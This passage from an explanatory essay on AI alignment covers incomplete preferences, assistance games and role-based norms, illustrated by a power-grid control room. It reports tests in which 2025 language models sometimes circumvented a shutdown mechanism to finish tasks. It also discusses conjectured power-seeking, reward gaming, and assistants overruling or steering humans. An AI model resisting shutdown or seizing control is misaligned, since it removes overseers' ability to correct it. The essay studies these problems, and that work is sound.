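The learning algorithms did significantly better than unaided practitioners, but not significantly better than practitioners who saw the score. The comparison may favour learning, because the algorithms used 148 of the expert's choices and the practitioners saw only 15. The algorithms also relied on eight quantities that a person had already chosen, so their results partly reflect human design. The simulator's original reward, which was also designed, did better than both the algorithms and the practitioners.

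In the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, Muslimani and colleagues changed only one part of a designed reward, the weight on progress along the track, which they learned from pairs of laps labelled by which was faster. Their method raised this weight from 1 to 7 and cut the average best lap time from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds. The standard learning method lowered the weight to 0.5, and the cars became slightly slower than with the original reward. Feedback can improve a designed function or make it worse, depending on how the algorithm handles choices it can't fit.

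Learned rewards also have weaknesses. A wrong choice model can distort them, and *RDA* (2026) points out that errors in them are hard to correct. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) argues that any proxy must meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimise, and recommends using learned rewards to help train a policy rather than as a full statement of what the system should maximise.

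## Acting without a settled utility function

The operators could write a function together and correct it with feedback, but the result would still settle every trade-off in advance, including trade-offs they had never considered. Some researchers would rather build AI systems that keep the conflicting preferences in the objective and hold back or ask when the conflict affects a decision.

### A theorem about populations

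Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues for this approach from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist. A hospital system that allocates doctors' time and money already makes such comparisons, because it affects how long patients live, how well they live and whether they can have children. Eckersley takes a theorem from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about four conditions that a ranking of populations should meet, other things being equal:

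- **Quality:** at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- **Dominance addition:** making everyone in a population better off, and also adding people with positive welfare, does not make things worse.
- **Inequality aversion:** take any high, middle and low levels of welfare, and any population at the high level. There is some larger group at the low level for which putting everyone in both groups at the middle level would be at least as good as leaving them unequal.
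- **Egalitarian dominance:** a perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.

Each condition sounds reasonable, but they contradict each other. Suppose a welfare of 100 is very high, while 1, 2 and 3 are very low but positive.

1. Let A be a population at 100 that satisfies the quality condition.
2. Raise everyone in A to 101 and add a large group at 1. By dominance addition, the result, A+, is at least as good as A.
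3. Let B have as many people as A+, all at 2. If the added group was large enough, inequality aversion makes B at least as good as A+.
4. Let Z have the same number of people, all at 3. By egalitarian dominance, Z is better than B.

So Z is better than A, but the quality condition makes A at least as good as Z. No utility function can satisfy all four conditions.

Arrow's theorem is about groups whose members disagree, whereas one person can hold all four of these views. Eckersley argues that learning from human feedback doesn't help, because supervisors who find all four compelling will give answers that form a cycle. Philosophers often respond by giving up one of the views. Some accept, for example, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into an AI system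 while people disagree so much about it.

### Two ways to represent doubt

Eckersley's first alternative is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs incomparable. Here it must leave at least two of the four comparisons open, because if only one were open, the other three would settle it by transitivity. For example, a system that ranks A+ at least as high as A, B at least as high as A+, and Z above B must also rank Z above A.

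The second alternative is a probability distribution over complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking each condition add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a cycle of *n* steps, at least one must be 1/*n* or more.

On the evening when the operators' majorities formed a cycle, the assistant might think each operator's ranking was equally likely to be right, which would give each remedy a one-third chance of being best. Eckersley suggests that a system take the action most likely to be best if it leads the next by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. With a margin of 20 percentage points, the assistant would ask. If new evidence raised the probability of Bram's ranking to 60% and lowered the others to 20% each, it would go ahead with redispatch, Bram's first choice.

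This rule ignores how much is at stake. The assistant would choose redispatch at 60% even if a mistake would cut power to a hospital. It could instead maximise the average of the utility functions it considers possible, but that average is itself a utility function. The assistant's uncertainty would then affect its behaviour only if it could learn more before acting.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful AI systems whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, while systems whose objectives are uncertain will do so only to people or systems that probably threaten a wide range of objectives. Neither conjecture has been proved, and the second is doubtful. If money and control would help with every objective a system considers possible, the system has a reason to acquire them whichever objective is right.

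### Learning the objective while helping

In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, which only the human knows. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines the game by its possible situations, the actions open to each player, the possible reward functions and a discount factor. The assistant can ask questions, and the human can choose actions to teach it about the reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning usually treats the human as someone to observe.

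Uncertainty can give the assistant a reason to accept supervision. Suppose its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 30 more than doing nothing and a 40% chance of being worth 20 less. It can act at once, do nothing, or let Anna approve or reject the plan.

| | Anna never errs | Anna errs 20% of the time | Anna errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | 10 | **10** |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
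| Let Anna decide | **18** | **12.8** | 7.6 |

If the assistant were certain that the plan was worth 30, letting Anna decide could never improve the result, and any chance that she would make a mistake would make it worse.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) builds on earlier work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and proves general versions of these results. If the human makes no errors, an uncertain robot always does at least as well by deferring. If the human makes errors, a robot that is certain of the human's utility function never defers, and an uncertain one may or may not. In 1,000 simulated games where the robot learned from 30 noisy preferences, robots that kept only a single best estimate of the utility function never deferred.

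These results depend on Anna having a reward function and knowing it, so the earlier doubts about whether one exists still apply. The assistant also needs a good model of her errors, and the right function must be among those it considers. If every candidate leaves out hospitals, watching Anna will make the assistant more confident in a wrong function, and it will stop asking. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees can also fail if the human and the robot have different beliefs about the world.

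Assistance games are also hard to solve. According to *AssistanceZero*, most earlier studies used small grid worlds with around ten possible goals or fewer, while its own environment has about 10^400. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which a human who acts like a teacher can reveal the goal in one move. Suppose someone wants a tower of red and blue blocks, but the assistant is unsure whether they want that or a red and green one. Either a red or a blue block would be an equally good start to the tower, but the assistant can infer the goal only if the person starts with blue.

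Teaching like this requires the person to know what the assistant is unsure about. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) also relies on the person, since it provides learning algorithms for both the human and the assistant. An operator dealing with an overloaded line may not have time to follow such an algorithm.

### Assisting people who disagree

A single person benefits from being honest with an assistant that is trying to maximise their utility. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) explains how this changes when there are several people. The robot in its model maximises the sum of everyone's utilities, while each person cares only about their own. As in the operators' vote, this gives Anna a reason to exaggerate her dislike of redispatch.

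Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that adding chance doesn't remove this problem. Broadly, a procedure that never rewards lying must allow only two outcomes, let one person decide, or choose at random between procedures of these kinds. Fickinger and colleagues also found that when a robot fits one reward to everyone's demonstrations, a person can quickly compute how to mislead it. They cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot released in 2016, as a real example of users distorting what a system learns. Pranksters taught it to make racist remarks within 24 hours of its release.

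Fickinger and colleagues propose learning from work that has real consequences for the person doing it. If Anna pretends to dislike redispatch during a real overload, she has to live with a remedy she likes less. They prove that nobody gains by lying if people care enough about the direct results of their own work compared with what the robot does later. In an example with three voters and three options, the share of preferences open to manipulation fell from a third to a ninth when each person's own choice mattered as much to them as the group's result.

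This favours learning from real shifts over learning in a simulator, where people can lie without suffering the consequences. But this protection against lying is weakest when the assistant will have a lot of influence. If it will run the grid for years, someone who wants to bias it has good reason to put up with a few evenings of inconvenience.

### Choosing between incomparable options

Assistance games usually assume that each person can compare every pair of options. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that standard AI methods cannot detect when this is false. A weighted sum gives every option a score, so it treats every pair as comparable. Keeping the objectives separate and listing the options that no other option beats on all of them also fails, because the list can include options that are easy to choose between, such as preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of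 cake.

Benavoli and colleagues let people say which options they can't choose between, then use several utility functions to explain those answers. In a simulated example with 100 choices, their method learned two functions that reproduced the choices. It could recover how each function ordered the options but not the function's scale.

Suppose Anna has one utility function for security and one for economy:

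| | Security | Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Switch now | 50 | 100 |
| Redispatch | 90 | 80 |
| Curtail the factory | 100 | 50 |
| Switch in ten minutes | 30 | 90 |

Benavoli and colleagues consider two rules for narrowing the options. The first rejects an option only if another is better on every utility function. It rejects the delayed switch, because switching now is better on both functions. The second keeps only options that are best on at least one function, so it also rejects redispatch, the compromise Anna might well want. Both rules leave more than one remedy, so the assistant needs another way to choose among those that remain.

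If Anna has to pick one of two incomparable options, the assistant may misunderstand her choice. She might weigh security and economy differently each evening, choosing switching when security gets less than a third of the weight and redispatch when it gets more. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if her weight varies slightly around some average, her choices look almost exactly like those of someone with one utility function who makes errors. An assistant confident in that function would then have a reason to overrule her, even though she had made no mistake.

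Letting Anna say "incomparable" avoids this mistake. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, if the human makes no errors, no other action is then better for the robot than deferring. They call this essentially equivalent to their earlier result, but it is weaker, because acting at once may be incomparable with deferring. In that case the theory doesn't require the robot to defer, and a designer who wants it to ask Anna has to add a rule saying so.

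Incomparability also complicates decisions about risk. Suppose a coin toss gives either 100 for security and 0 for economy, or the reverse, while a safe plan gives 40 for each. The coin toss has an expected value of 50 on both functions, so an assistant that compares expected values prefers it. Yet neither result of the toss is preferable to the safe plan, since each is worse on one function. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that this conflict is general. If preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes, the independence axiom is inconsistent with the principle that we should prefer one lottery to another only if some result of the first is preferable to some result of the second. The paper favours giving up independence.

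### Giving one goal strict priority

Perhaps some goals, such as obeying a shutdown instruction, should never be traded off against others. In tests that Benavoli and colleagues cite, several language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. If a robot gets a bonus of 1,000 for obeying a shutdown instruction and 10 for each further task, it gains by disobeying whenever that allows more than 100 extra tasks. An infinite bonus fails too, because infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 8, so the robot could no longer tell a good way of doing its task from a bad one.

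Benavoli and colleagues solve this with a lexicographic utility, under which the robot ranks options by how well they comply with the instruction and considers the task only to break ties. Such preferences violate the continuity axiom and are called "non-Archimedean", meaning that no amount of one good can make up for a loss of another.

Strict priority causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that "do not kill" could forbid a robot to drive, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. If the control room gave preventing blackouts strict priority over cost, the assistant would spend any amount to lower the risk from 1% to 0.999%. Benavoli and colleagues think strict priority is easier to apply to shutdown because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its effects, for example by having a qualified pilot ready when an autopilot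 switches off. Even so, a robot might put slightly raising its chance of receiving a future shutdown instruction ahead of all its work, unless designers limited the rule to instructions already given.

### What open questions cost

An assistant that acts only when one option is best on every criterion will often do nothing. If each criterion is independent and equally likely to favour either of two options, the chance that one option wins on all of them is 50% with two criteria, 6% with five and 0.2% with ten. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the human keeps the status quo unless the robot's proposal is better on every utility function. But the status quo may be the worst option, for example when a power line is overloaded.

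Merging several people's preferences has a similar drawback. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) explains that Arrow's theorem does not apply if the group's ranking may leave some pairs of options unranked, because the group can then keep only the preferences that everyone shares. But this gives everyone a veto, so it would settle nothing on the evening of the operators' cycle.

An AI without a settled utility function can ask for help, but questions take time. Benavoli and colleagues expect robots to defer more often when they have to learn several utility functions. They prove that if asking is penalised, a robot that is certain of the human's utilities never asks, and they advise people who value their supervisory role not to penalise questions. Following that advice would not remove the delay. If the assistant asked at 5% of the steps in the simulated grid described earlier, it would interrupt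 the operators about 100 times a week. Wang notes that a self-driving car has to choose a path at every time step, so it can't ask a person each time.

Asking questions also helps more when the assistant doesn't know a person's preferences than when those preferences conflict. Anna can tell the assistant whether she cares about the factory, but if she can't compare two remedies, asking her again won't give her a preference between them. Wang argues that people can sometimes make such choices by deliberating until they form a preference. An AI that did the same would be changing its own objective, which designers may not want to allow.

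A tie-breaking rule lets the assistant act without delaying or asking questions, but it can turn the open objective back into a utility function. Suppose the assistant first rejects every remedy that another beats on both functions, then picks the remaining remedy with the highest weighted sum. A remedy that loses on both functions could never have had the highest weighted sum, so the assistant would make the same choices if it used only the weights. The weights would also be somewhat arbitrary, because the learned functions have no common scale.

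Choosing the cheapest surviving remedy is worse. The cheapest remedy always survives unless another is equally cheap and more secure, so the assistant would minimise cost and use security only to break ties, although its stated objective gives neither function priority. Choosing at random avoids a fixed ranking but treats similar cases differently. Never accepting an option worse than one already turned down protects an agent from money pumps but doesn't determine its first choice.

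Designers who leave an AI's objective unsettled should publish the tie-breaking rule along with the objective and test the two together. If the rule favors security, for instance, operators could check how often it changed the AI's recommendation.

### Norms suited to a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should aim to follow norms suited to its role rather than to satisfy preferences. The people the system affects would negotiate and agree on these norms. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, for example, and a personal assistant should help its user without harming others. Preferences are still useful evidence, but they depend on context, change over time and result from deeper reasons and values.

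They point out that developers already do something like this. Labellers who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, rather than which they would personally enjoy, so their choices teach the model a standard for assistants. Standards can differ between roles. In an example from Li's *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026), nurses may focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while physicians may focus on diagnosis and treatment, and pooling their judgements could hide the difference.

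Norms can also protect people whose preferences would be outweighed by those of the majority. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto. They think people will find it easier to agree on a limited set of rules than on a ranking of every possible outcome. The approach also doesn't depend on any developer being impartial enough to maximise everyone's welfare.

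Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that incomplete preferences could be useful for assistants that move between many tasks. An assistant that adds up rewards across tasks has a reason to steer its user towards easy requests. They propose that the assistant instead compare two courses of action only if it receives the same requests at the same times in both, and otherwise treat them as incomparable. It would then try to do each task well without preferring one request to another. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

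People may fail to agree on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that designers could use norms people would hypothetically agree on, and that where a system hardly affects outsiders, each group can run its own. Neither answer helps much with a shared power line, because every remedy affects outsiders, and predicting what people would agree to requires knowing a lot about their preferences. Li adds that consultation burdens the groups consulted, and that groups without good ways to organise may end up with worse norms.

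A more basic objection is that norms conflict too. Suppose the control room has agreed to respect the N-1 standard and to avoid cutting off customers. If one evening only cutting off customers would restore the standard, the assistant has to break one of the two norms. Operators already depart from the N-1 standard at times, and deciding how far to go means weighing a small risk of a blackout against other harms. Ranking the norms strictly would avoid this weighing but bring back the problem of the robot that may not drive.

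Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept much of this objection. They agree that people are often willing to weigh their values against each other within a narrow task, and that a utility function can then be appropriate. But they reject extending those weights to everything a person or a society cares about. The operators, the factory and the residents could agree on how much extra blackout risk to accept to keep the factory running, and revise that figure after a bad winter, without agreeing on how heavily to weigh blackouts in other decisions.
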